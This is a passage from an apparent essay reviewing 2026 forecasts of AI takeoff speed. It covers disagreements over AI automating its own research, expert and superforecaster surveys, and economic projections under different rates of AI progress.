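Kokotajlo and Erdil's discussion in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) shows how much takeoff forecasts depend on feedback. Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over whether better AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that, over the next three years, this feedback loop becomes strong enough to bring something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate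 all of AI research in 2027, although it could take until 2029. He thinks remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly.

Patel reports that neither of them considers this a huge difference in probability. But in odds, 50 percent is four times 20 percent and nine times 10 percent, while all the pace scores together come to only 2.2. Two people could agree on every score in the table and still disagree as much as Kokotajlo and Erdil do. Their disagreement is mostly about what happens after AI can do the research, and little of the evidence from 2024 to 2026 bears on that.

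Even Erdil's example would just miss the standard for a jump. Ten years of progress in six months would put a model nine and a half years ahead of trend, but only if the company built no other models in between. If it built a new model every month, each would be about a year and a half ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of an expert panel and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants estimated when a commercially available system could outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming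 this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Those answers imply roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and a 40 percent chance by 2050, allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. The AI Futures Project gives a similar milestone a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts have been too cautious. Experts expected the longest task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's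 GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. However, the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

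This is a reason to expect the panel's milestone before 2050, but it does not show how long before. The panel expected slower progress on programming tests than occurred, but that error does not show how wrong it is about every office job. The panel's median also combines many arguments. In the earlier round, for example, some people attributed the boom in data centres to a bubble and others to agents that would greatly increase companies' revenue. The experts answered months before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the famous proofs of the autumn.

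### Capable AI and the physical world

People who agree on when capable AI will arrive may still disagree about how soon it will change the physical world. Cotra (2026) argues in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that this difference now explains much of the disagreement about AI risk. Many people who expect artificial general intelligence within a few years but are not especially worried also expect it to take a long time to change much.

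Cotra suggests imagining that, in 2028, AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. How many years' worth of progress at the old rate would those fields then make each calendar year?

On the fast view, AI improves itself far beyond human ability within months and then develops technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also has to automate factories, chip production and other physical work before the self-improvement loop becomes strong, so the world takes years to become unrecognisable. Many sceptics expect no takeoff. They think automated science might speed up research modestly, or only keep it from slowing.

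Differing definitions add to the confusion. Cotra suspects that people who expect general intelligence in a year or two often have a milder version in mind. If so, they will also expect a longer gap between it and superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines the end of that gap as the point when an AI system with control of laboratories and factories could advance technology by a century in one year. The essay gives uneven skills as one reason the gap might be long. An AI system might beat experts because it is vastly better in some ways, while still making mistakes that no expert would make.

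*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for Cotra's view. The researchers asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views about how quickly AI would improve.

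In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and automated researchers can finish years of work in months or days. Economists forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050 in this scenario, a rate at which an economy takes 20 years to double. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires growth of about 19 percent, so by this measure the economists expect no takeoff even in the rapid scenario.

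Part of this disagreement may still be about takeoff. The scenario specifies how capable AI is in 2030 but not how quickly it improves afterwards. Someone who expects AI to stay near that level will forecast very different growth from someone who expects it to be far more capable a year later. Measuring AI's research skills would not settle this by itself. That is partly why METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey asking eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical cases.

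The value of a lead also depends on whether takeoff is fast or slow. On the fast view, a developer or country six months ahead in AI might gain weapons centuries ahead of its rivals', but if automated science changes little, its weapons might be only slightly better. On the slow view, robots and factories should be improving visibly before AI can do all of scientists' thinking, while on the fast view, physical technology might look fairly ordinary until after AI had become superhuman.
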